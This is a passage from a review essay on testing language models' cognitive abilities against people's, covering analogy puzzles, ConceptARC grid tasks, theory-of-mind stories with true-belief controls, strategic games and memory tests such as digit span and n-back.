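The most detailed dispute about memorisation concerns letter-string analogies, in which abc changes to abd. It began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which concluded from GPT-3's high scores that analogical reasoning had emerged in the model. Hodel and West (2023), in their *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 might be reciting training data. They wrote new problems using a scrambled alphabet, in which k w b f z t is one run of neighbouring letters and q a h v g m another.

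In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. Only the last letter changes, and m comes two places after v in the invented alphabet, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the one two places later. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t.

Wrong answers to this problem help identify the solver's mistake. A solver who finds the rule but goes back to the ordinary alphabet will answer k w b h, because h is two places after f in that alphabet. One who uses the invented alphabet but moves only one place will answer k w b z.

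Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran the test systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They created 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and others made of symbols, then gave problems to 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, across all the alphabets, people answered 75% correctly, GPT-3 49%, GPT-3.5 35% and GPT-4 45%. The models' scores fell most with symbols, while people's changed little. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, partly because people also did badly.

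A related test used grids of digits with one entry missing. In a simple example, the rows are 2 5 6, then 5 6 2, then 6 2 and a blank, which should be 5. Lewis and Mitchell either replaced the digits with symbols or moved the blank away from its usual place at the bottom right:

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |
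| Blank in another position | 77% | 48% | 48% |

Replacing the digits made almost no difference, but moving the blank lowered the models' scores by about 33 points without lowering people's. An experimenter who had tried only new surface content would therefore have called the models robust.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the invented alphabets require precise counting, which language models are known to do poorly, and that counting is separate from reasoning by analogy. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to look up the positions of letters. It did about as well as people, whereas GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Memorisation did not seem to explain the success, since the version with code did just as well on a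 second, newly invented alphabet.

The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count, however. The prompt for the version without code told it to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning at length, which may explain some of the improvement. The counting explanation still has some support, because on problems that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter, the version with code got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the gap.

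Lewis and Mitchell had also tested whether models could name the letter before or after a given one in an invented alphabet, and accuracy was generally high. Counting difficulties therefore seem to explain errors on problems that skip letters better than errors on problems that move one place. They also do not obviously explain errors on the grid problems, because GPT-4 could say where the blank was every time.

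The two sides partly disagree about what an analogy test should measure. If it should measure finding the rule, counting is an auxiliary demand, and letting the model use code is like giving a person a pencil. If it should measure applying a known relation in unfamiliar surroundings, a model that fails without code has failed the test. Webb and colleagues agree that people don't write code to find a letter's position, so their evidence supports a match in accuracy but doesn't settle whether the model solves the problems as people do. Neither side tested reasoning models.

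### Correct answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC is the set of coloured-grid puzzles that Mitchell's group used to compare people's rules with those of models. Every puzzle follows an invented rule. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) found a large gap between people and GPT-4. By 2025, reasoning models had closed the gap in accuracy. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models 480 puzzles as text, with a digit for each colour. OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid 77% of the time, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures.

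The rules that people and models stated were less alike. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. The digits were an arbitrary code that people looking at colours could not have used. Models generally referred to cells, rows and numbers more often than people did, while people more often described objects and shapes.

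About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with 7% of people's. Mitchell's essay reports that about 90% of people's rules were the intended ones, but this figure leaves out the roughly 19% of their rules that the researchers could not classify. When those are included, people clearly stated the intended rule for only about 74% of their correct grids. If most of the unclear rules were unintended, the gap between people and o3 would nearly disappear. The researchers also did not test whether people who saw digits would take the same shortcuts.

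The models' scores fell sharply when the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of digits. Even with programming tools, o3 produced only 29% of the grids correctly, though it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Accuracy therefore underestimated o3's grasp of the rules when it worked from images, although it had overestimated it when o3 worked from text.

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the original three. The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the individual grids. Every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

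These two numbers together show that the model often applies a rule to some grids and not to others. If it either grasped a rule completely or missed it, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If its successes were independent of the puzzle, it would have done so in about 1% (0.63 to the tenth power). The actual result lies between the two. The models in this study all had public weights, and most were fairly small, so stronger ones may be more consistent.

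Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. Puzzles that produced similar states tended to share an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, rather than a concept, such as inside and outside. The models had therefore formed some general categories, but not the ones people had used to design the puzzles. Without comparable evidence from people, we can't conclude that the models' categories are alien.

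Another follow-up tests whether a model can use a rule in more than one way. Passing a test tells us a lot about a person because someone who passes can usually handle closely related questions too. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues coined the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model passes but lacks the understanding that a pass would indicate in a person. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, looked for such cases with grid puzzles from the older ARC benchmark. Besides producing the right grid, a model had to do five things:

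- write a program that carries out the rule;
- tell valid examples from invalid ones;
- make up a new example;
- repair a faulty one;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five further tests for only 21% to 58%. The models passed all five tests for 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand. Some fall is inevitable when a solver has to pass five tests instead of one, but the models' self-contradictions are harder to dismiss. When a model had stated the rule correctly in a program but then failed one of three other tests, its wrong answer agreed with that program only about a fifth of the time.

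People also break rules they can state, and *PotARCin* has no formal human comparison. Two or three team members tried to produce the right grid for each new puzzle, and the team kept the puzzle if at least one of them succeeded. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. The results show that a correct grid is a poor guide to what else a model can do with a rule, but they don't yet show that people are much more consistent.

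### When a bias disappears

GPT-3 gave the usual human answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and later models gave the right one. This made their pattern of errors less like the average person's. But someone who has studied mathematics may also see at once that the ball costs 5 cents, and nobody would call that person less human. So when a model stops making an error, it may have become better at reasoning the way people do, or it may get the answer in another way, such as by having seen the solution more often in training.

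A more informative test is whether the bias returns when it would in people. People rely more on the believability of a conclusion when they have to answer quickly. An experimenter could limit how many steps a reasoning model writes, using new arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. If the model then began to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, as hurried people do, its errors under pressure would also shift in the same direction as theirs. If it made scattered errors unrelated to believability, its earlier success would look less human-like. The arguments have to be difficult enough, because a model that gets everything right in both conditions cannot show an effect.

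Many biases can also persist in a model that reasons better. For example, no calculation shows how much risk a person ought to accept, so a model can become more accurate and still strongly prefer safe options. In the study of 18 decision biases, GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 but also more biased in several contexts.

Tang and Kejriwal report a study in which Su and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the newsvendor problem, where a seller has to decide how many newspapers to order before knowing how many customers will come. People tend to chase demand, ordering more after a busy day even when that day's sales don't help predict the next day's. They also order too few because they dislike having unsold copies. GPT-4 chased demand more strongly than people do but showed no aversion to unsold copies.

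## Adding control conditions: the case of theory of mind

In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering questions about arithmetic, clocks and playing cards by tapping his hoof. He answered correctly even when his trainer was absent, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that Hans could not do arithmetic and instead stopped tapping when he saw small, involuntary changes in people's expressions.

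More questions of the original kind would never have exposed this, because a horse that calculates and a horse that reads faces both answer them correctly. Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, where she sets out six principles for researchers:

- watch for your own tendency to see human traits in animals and machines;
- doubt every hypothesis, including yours, and design controls for other ways of producing the behaviour;
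- test new variations of the items;
- ask what mechanism produces the answers;
- separate what a system can do from what it manages to show on a test;
- study the errors, and welcome negative results.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Researchers who disagree about whether language models have this ability often accept the same test scores but differ over the control conditions.

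### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with stories in which a character believes something false, because if the belief were true, a participant could answer correctly by describing the facts. Children begin to pass these tests at about age four.

In an unexpected-transfer story, someone moves an object while its owner is away. Sally hides a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box, and the participant says where Sally will look for it. In an unexpected-contents story, a container holds something other than what its label or appearance suggests. Here is an item of this kind, slightly reworded, from a set that the psychologist Michal Kosinski used to test language models:

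> A bag is full of popcorn, with no chocolate in it, but its label reads "chocolate" rather than "popcorn". Sam comes across the bag for the first time. She leaves it closed and reads the label.

The model then completes two sentences, each in a fresh prompt. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ____. The right word is "popcorn", and a model that gets this wrong has not followed the story. In the other, Sam phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of ____. She hasn't looked inside, so the right word is "chocolate". The story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so a model can't succeed by choosing the more frequent word.

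### How true-belief stories changed the scores

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that, on a set of 40 false-belief tasks, the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% and the second about 70%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next version, an early GPT-3.5 model called davinci-003, reached 93%. That put it level with nine-year-old children.

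A model could get these scores without tracking what anybody believes. It might repeat the label whenever a character reads one, or assume that characters in such stories are always mistaken. After criticism from reviewers and other researchers, Kosinski added controls in a revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). Each false-belief story came with three nearly identical stories in which the character's belief is true. The table shows the answers the two shortcuts would produce in the popcorn story, and how often GPT-4 answered correctly in 1,000 attempts.

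| Story | Right answer | "Repeat the label" | "The character is mistaken" | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam sees only the label | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate | 100% |
| Sam looks inside, then reads the label | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate | 88.5% |
| The label is correct | Popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | 99.7% |
| A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and she believes it | Popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate | 99.6% |

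Kosinski also swapped the contents and the label in all four stories, in case a model simply preferred one of the words. Each task therefore had eight stories, with two sentences to complete for each, and a model had to complete all sixteen correctly to solve the task. Davinci-003, which had scored 93%, now solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%.

Kosinski changed the scoring as well as adding controls, and either change could have contributed to the fall from 93% to 20%. A model that completed 90% of sentences correctly, with its errors spread at random, would get all sixteen sentences in a task right only about 19% of the time (0.9 to the sixteenth power). Davinci-003 may have made scattered errors, or it may have failed one type of control nearly every time. Readers can't tell which from the overall score, so researchers should report results for each type of story separately.

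Kosinski compared GPT-4's score of 75% with the performance of six-year-olds. The children's results come from past studies that did not use his sixteen-sentence tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how a child would do on those tasks.

### Small changes that should reverse the answer

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had responded to Kosinski's first version by altering two of its stories. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work, and then John comes back. In the originals, Sam should expect chocolate and John should expect the cat to be in the basket. Each alteration removes the reason for the false belief. Ullman tested GPT-3.5, the best performer in Kosinski's first version.

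| Alteration | Why the original answer is now wrong | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes it | She knows to ignore the label | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | She knows what she put in | 87% |
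| The cat's containers are transparent | John can see the cat | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | John can see the cat | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | John knows about the move | 97% |
| The question is about Mark | Mark moved the cat himself | 99% |

GPT-3.5 gave the original answer every time. The question about Mark is revealing because it leaves the events almost unchanged. A model that had learned from many similar stories that people look in the wrong place would also give the same answer about both men.

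The exact wording and spacing of the prompt also mattered. In the transparent-bag version, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, with a probability of 58%, when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had at first reported chocolate for this sentence as well, then traced that result to an accidental double space in the prompt. No plausible theory of how anyone reasons about beliefs would predict that an extra space could change the answer.

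Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly, such as 5 × 5, but fails completely on 213 × 261, the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers, not that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

Ullman also rejects Kosinski's argument that researchers must either accept that models which pass have theory of mind or doubt the tests that psychologists use on children. He replies that a test can be valid for people and still prove little about a machine, because we may consider how each is likely to produce its answers. The likelihood ratio supports his reply, because a four-year-old is unlikely to have memorised the pattern of false-belief stories, so a pass rules out more alternative explanations for the child than for the model.

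### Whether the altered stories test something else

Ullman's argument would be stronger with human scores on the altered stories. He relies instead on findings that young children understand transparent containers and know whom to trust. People would therefore probably do well, but not on all eight stories, because some people would surely find a few of them confusing. If Sam cannot read, she has no reason to expect either food, yet the prompt requires the model to name one. In the phone-call story, John believes Mark's message, but the text still states that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. The story about Mark includes a similar statement about both men.

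The alterations may also require more than reasoning about beliefs. To answer the transparent-bag question, a model has to infer that Sam can see through the plastic, that she therefore recognises the popcorn, and that she trusts what she sees over the label. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) tested these inferences by changing the story in small steps. The models often failed because they did not make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. Kosinski's control is easier in this respect because it states that Sam looks inside.

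This makes the failure more specific, but it is still a failure. People make such inferences without help, and someone who needed a reminder that others can see through glass would predict behaviour poorly. Whether the extra step is an auxiliary demand depends on what the test is meant to measure, as in the dispute over counting in letter analogies. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about theory of mind to a similar ambiguity. Some researchers ask whether models match human behaviour, and others ask whether they match the computations behind it.

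### A wrong answer that hid a correct inference

Controls can also raise an estimate of what a model can do. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) gave five tests to GPT and Llama 2 models and compared their results with those of 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on the tests of false beliefs, irony, indirect requests, and "strange stories" about things like lies and misdirection, but it did worse on the test of faux pas.

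In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, a visitor calls the curtains in a friend's new home horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. Test-takers must then say whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. Llama 2 scored better than people, but GPT models tended to reply that the story did not give enough information to decide, which counted as an error.

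Strachan and colleagues then asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, and GPT-4 answered correctly. It had drawn the right inference but had avoided committing to it. They also varied the stories so that the speaker was more or less likely to know. Llama 2 tended to answer that the speaker did not know even when the story suggested otherwise, so its high score probably reflected a bias towards that answer. The original test had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order.

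GPT-4's caution still makes it different from people, who readily answer the original question. But the difference is in when the model commits to an answer, and someone trying to improve its social reasoning would need to know that.

### Whether reasoning models withstand the alterations

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote a new story for each alteration in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude, and ran Claude again with reasoning switched off.

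The reasoning models usually passed the stories about labels, trusted friends and phone calls. Claude answered all of these correctly with reasoning, but lost points on several without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes the label himself, then reads "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude said that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but changed its answer when the researchers asked why. The researchers interpret the results as a gain in robustness, meaning that the models could already solve such problems and reasoning helps them find the solution more reliably.

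Almost every model still failed on two alterations. In the first, a flower moves from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium while its owner, Adu, is out. In the second, it moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Only GPT-5 earned any credit on the first, and no model earned any on the second. Claude's summary of its reasoning called the suitcase story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

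De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the room, which language models lack. Claude's summary would fit just as well if the model had recognised a familiar type of story and given the usual answer. The wording may also have prompted the answer. Ullman wrote that John looks around the room, but the new version leaves this out and states that Adu doesn't know what happened. A person might reasonably answer that Adu, on walking in, still thinks the flower is on the chest. The study has no human scores to settle this, and it used only one story per alteration.

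The paper also reports results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues obtained with a larger set of stories, ParaphrasedToMi, which includes both false and true beliefs:

| Model | Correct on false beliefs | Correct on true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
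| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The false-belief scores alone overstate how close reasoning came to solving the problem. A model that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones, and o3-mini moved towards this pattern as it reasoned for longer. More reasoning effort did not make OpenAI's o1 worse on true beliefs, but both models still did much worse than GPT-4o when the character was right.

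### Forty-six tasks and a weakness in perception

False beliefs are only part of theory of mind. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, assembled 46 types of task covering emotions, desires, intentions, knowledge and perception as well as beliefs, adapting most from psychology and designing a few themselves. They asked 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on these tasks, in Chinese and English. Each question appeared five times with its four options in different orders, so that a model could not gain by favouring one position.

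The best models, including GPT-5.1, scored above 80% overall. Most models did well on emotions, desires and non-literal language. On perception, which covers what another person can see or sense, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The two human experts who labelled each perception question always agreed on the answer.

The order of difficulty also differed from children's. Young children learn early that someone who has seen inside a box knows what it contains, and only later that people can hide their emotions. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on the task linking seeing to knowing. Tong and colleagues suggest that models imitate theory of mind through patterns in language, without the basis in perception that children have.

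The difference in error pattern is striking, but its size is uncertain. Agreement between two trained experts shows that a question is clear, but it doesn't measure how ordinary people would score on it. All the models had to answer immediately with an option letter, which is a disadvantage on problems that take several steps. The questions in one spatial task were all versions of five examples with the nouns changed, so a model that misread one example would have failed many questions for the same reason.

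Still, the weakness is consistent with the earlier results. GPT-3.5 failed when Sam could see through the bag, and reasoning models failed when the flower was in plain view, yet GPT-4 usually succeeded when the story stated that Sam looked inside. Different researchers used different stories and models, and in each case the models had trouble working out what a character could see. This description is more specific than saying that models lack theory of mind, and it can be used to predict which new stories they will get wrong.

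### The curse of knowledge

People are not perfect at theory of mind either. Someone who knows a fact tends to overestimate how likely others are to know it, a bias called the curse of knowledge. An adult who knows that an object is now in the red box may slightly overestimate the chance that an uninformed person will look there, even though she understands that the person has no reason to.

A researcher can measure the bias by comparing participants who know the object's true location with others who don't:

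$$\text{bias} = P(\text{looks there} \mid \text{participant knows}) - P(\text{looks there} \mid \text{participant does not know})$$

Each term is the average probability participants give to the uninformed character looking in the object's true location. That character has the same information in both conditions, so the difference should be zero for a perfect reasoner. With a model, the researcher can run both conditions on the same system, each in a fresh prompt.

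A model with no bias would predict the character's behaviour more accurately than people do, but its pattern of errors would be less human-like. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot's contribution to *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind and AI, is titled "Perfect Theory of Mind or Missing Human Biases?", after these two interpretations. In their introduction, the editors note that engineers treat a bias as a flaw to correct, whereas cognitive scientists treat it as evidence of how a mind is organised. A missing bias can also be evidence, because if people show the bias when they cannot fully set aside what they know, a model without it probably separates its own information from the character's in some other way.

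Kosinski's results don't settle the matter. GPT-4 answered "chocolate" in all 1,000 attempts, so the popcorn it had read about had no visible effect on its prediction of Sam's belief. But the question is so easy that most adults would also answer "chocolate" every time. A graded judgment about a less obvious case would be a more sensitive test. It would also need a control for wording, because a model might favour the true location only because the prompt mentions it more often or more recently.

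### From predicting a belief to acting on it

According to Li and colleagues, Riemer and colleagues distinguish "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. Riemer and colleagues found that models could be strong at literal theory of mind without being good at the functional kind. Story questions mostly test literal theory of mind, because the model never has to interact with the character.

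*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested the second with two games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program that anticipated how they would respond to its choices. The models played in two conditions. In one, a plain prompt gave them the rules and the history of play, and they chose an action. In the other, they first predicted the employer's choice, and that prediction was used to select the best reply. GPT-5 received only the plain prompt because it reasons without being told to.

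| Player | Rounds in which it worked | Average payoff (0 to 1) | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 0.55 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek, plain prompt | 1% | 0.36 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 0.50 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 5% | 0.37 | Not measured |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 0.56 | Above chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 23% | 0.45 | Below chance |
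| GPT-5, plain prompt | 34% | 0.53 | Not measured |

Predicting first raised every model's payoff, Gemini's by more than half. For GPT-4.1, the obvious explanation is that it predicted the employer well and acted accordingly. DeepSeek and Gemini can't have gained this way, because their predictions were at or below chance. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, which an opponent can easily exploit. Making predictions led it to vary its choices, and that alone may have helped. Groups that switched more often also tended to earn more. A further condition in which the model replied to random predictions would show how much of the gain came from varying its choices.

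Sohail and colleagues also fitted several mathematical models of strategy to the choices. The model that best described people assumes that players consider how their own actions will influence the opponent. It also fitted GPT-5 best, and reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and how much GPT-5 earned. But it underestimated how often GPT-5 switched, so the match in mechanism is only partial.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors. The models' version used arbitrary letters instead of the usual names, because language models are biased in the ordinary game. Players faced three programs with different depths of reasoning, from a simple one to one that anticipated the player's own predictions. People earned slightly less against the deeper programs. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three, and its advantage grew with the program's depth.

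GPT-5's results are good evidence that some models can use predictions about an opponent without being reminded to make them, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 does so the way people do. GPT-5 had the history of play in its prompt, while people had to remember it and choose within three seconds. Each person also faced all three programs, whereas each run of a model faced only one. A system that looked for patterns in the program's choices might also win without representing the program as having beliefs.

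### A checklist of controls

Each explanation of a theory-of-mind score predicts a different result on some control. If a researcher can add only two things to a false-belief test, the best choices are matched true-belief stories and human scores on every version, because most of the disputes above depend on one or the other.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
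| The model assumes that characters are mistaken | Matched true-belief stories, scored separately | High scores on false beliefs, low scores on true ones |
| It responds to the order, frequency or position of words | Swap contents and labels, balance the mentions, rotate the options | The answer follows the word or position, not the story |
| It has lost track of the events | Ask about the facts as well as the belief | It gets the facts wrong too |
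| It misses what the character can see | State in steps that the character looks, sees and recognises | The errors disappear once the text states the missing step |
| It is reluctant to commit | Ask which answer is more likely, in stories where the likelihood varies | It chooses correctly and changes its choice with the story |
| The altered story is confusing | Give the same text to people | People make the same errors |
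| It predicts well but does not use the prediction | Score predictions and actions separately | Accurate predictions with poor choices |
| It wins a game by being hard to predict | Have it reply to random predictions | The payoff stays the same |

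## Giving people and models the same memory and attention tests

In a digit-span test, a participant sees or hears digits one at a time and then repeats them in order. The lists get longer until the participant fails, which for most adults happens at around seven digits. Each digit disappears before the next one appears, so the person has to remember the list. When a model takes the test, the digits are still in its prompt when it answers, so its task is closer to copying.

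Other differences put the model at a disadvantage. People usually get practice trials with feedback, and they can ask the experimenter what an instruction means. A model typically gets the instructions once and answers whether or not it has understood them. Many attention tests are hard for people largely because they have to respond quickly, but a model isn't under time pressure.

### Matching the conditions

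*Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) describes a case where unequal conditions changed the result. Lakretz and colleagues had reported that GPT-2 chose the wrong verb in sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds is/are", where "are" has to agree with "keys". The people they tested had read instructions, completed 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer, whereas GPT-2 received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen then gave another model, Chinchilla, a prompt with example sentences of similar structure, and it outperformed the people. He also suspected that the people had started at chance and learned the task during the experiment.

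Ivanova advises testing people and models under similar conditions. If people need instructions and practice to do well, the model should get them too, but if people do well without them, a model with human-level ability should as well. Experimenters who depart from this should say so and justify it.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) connect this problem with work on "species-fair" comparisons, including a 2020 article by the psychologist Chaz Firestone on performance and competence in people and machines. Fair comparisons matter because, if people and models are tested under different conditions, a difference in performance may not reflect a difference in competence.

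Hu and Frank tested this on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (individual weights). They tested the models on the same problems using a more demanding method and a less demanding one. In one variant of the bat-and-ball problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The more demanding method had the model write out the price of the coat, while the other checked whether it gave the right answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting wrong answer, $3. For grammar, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences.

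Models generally scored higher on the less demanding version, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. This trend was statistically reliable for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for problems like the coat. Guessing may explain part of the gap on the reasoning problems, because a random choice between two answers is right half the time and a randomly written answer is almost never right. The grammar results don't have this problem because a guesser would score 50% on both versions.

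These results give researchers a reason to doubt some failures, but a model's defender could blame any failure on an auxiliary demand. Hu and Frank's distinction between a purer test and an easier one helps limit such excuses. In a test of arithmetic, using smaller numbers makes the test easier, while replacing a word problem with a plain sum makes it purer by removing a demand unrelated to arithmetic. An excuse is therefore convincing only if it names a specific demand and the model succeeds once the experimenter removes that demand without making the rest of the problem easier.

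### Repeating a list

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average. Every model repeated lists of up to 20 digits perfectly, and the models were nearly perfect on the other nine tasks.

The 54 models that Hou and colleagues tested with CogBattery were much less reliable. All had public weights, and they ranged from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. Only three, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, reasoned before answering. We therefore can't infer from these results how the strongest commercial models would do. Hou and colleagues also didn't give people the text versions of the tasks. They took the human scores from earlier studies, most of which used the original tasks, so a gap between people and models may partly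 come from the change of format.

The models correctly repeated 75% of nine-digit sequences forwards, while people managed 33%. But when repeating three digits backwards, the models succeeded 61% of the time and people 96%. Overall, reversing the order lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the models' by about 42. This error pattern is not human-like, because a person who could repeat nine digits forwards would hardly ever fail to reverse three.

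Hou and colleagues do not treat any of these scores as estimates of memory capacity, because the digits stayed in the prompt. The trouble with reversal may be limited to weaker models, since Wang and colleagues' models were nearly perfect in both directions. Reversing digits in the prompt is also a different task from recalling a fact stored in the weights in reverse.

In another CogBattery task, participants recall the same list of 16 words over five rounds. People remembered 7.2 words in the first round and gained about 1.5 with each further round. The models produced 13.5 words in the first round and then got slightly worse. They had little room to improve because the list was still in their context, so their scores don't show that they can't learn. More surprisingly, when asked whether particular words had been on the list, models accepted 28% of the words that had not, compared with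 4% for people.

People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, which psychologists call the serial position effect. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and two smaller models for this effect using lists of 12 words. The models recognised every word, so there was no effect. This is weak evidence that models differ from people, because perfect scores can't show whether the middle is harder to remember. The test also measured recognition, which depends less on position in people than recall does. Cao and colleagues note that other researchers have found a similar weakness for the middle of the text when models process very long prompts.

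### N-back and the claim of a human-like memory limit

In the n-back task, participants see one letter after another and say whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version, the third letter in the sequence G, V, G is a match. Participants have to keep updating the letters they hold in mind, and their performance typically falls sharply at 3-back.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, reported the same fall in GPT-3.5. They measured performance by how well the model separated matches from non-matches:

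$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of matches that get a "match" response, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that get one. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A participant who responds "match" equally often to matches and non-matches has a *d′* of 0. Gong and colleagues took a model's capacity to be the value of *n* at which its *d′* fell to about 1. For GPT-3.5 this was 3, which they called strikingly similar to the human limit.

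One of their variants makes this interpretation doubtful. When they surrounded each letter with symbols such as # and $ and told GPT-3.5 to ignore the symbols, its *d′* was not reliably above 1 even at 1-back. By the same rule, its memory would hold at most one letter. The symbols more likely made it harder for the model to find or compare the letters.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, proposed that models do badly at least partly because they misunderstand the task or lose track of it. They used the same letter sequences but had the model name the earlier letter before answering, for example "f and e are different". This shows which letter the model is comparing against. For four of their eight models, the table gives the share of trials in which the model named the right letter.

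| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

On the 2-back task, Qwen nearly always named the letter one place back instead of two, even after seeing a complete worked example. A person who did this would seem to have misunderstood the instructions. Gemma started with the right task, but about halfway through the sequence it was naming the letter one place back more often than the correct one. When the researchers replaced its earlier answers with 1-back responses, it became more likely to continue giving them.

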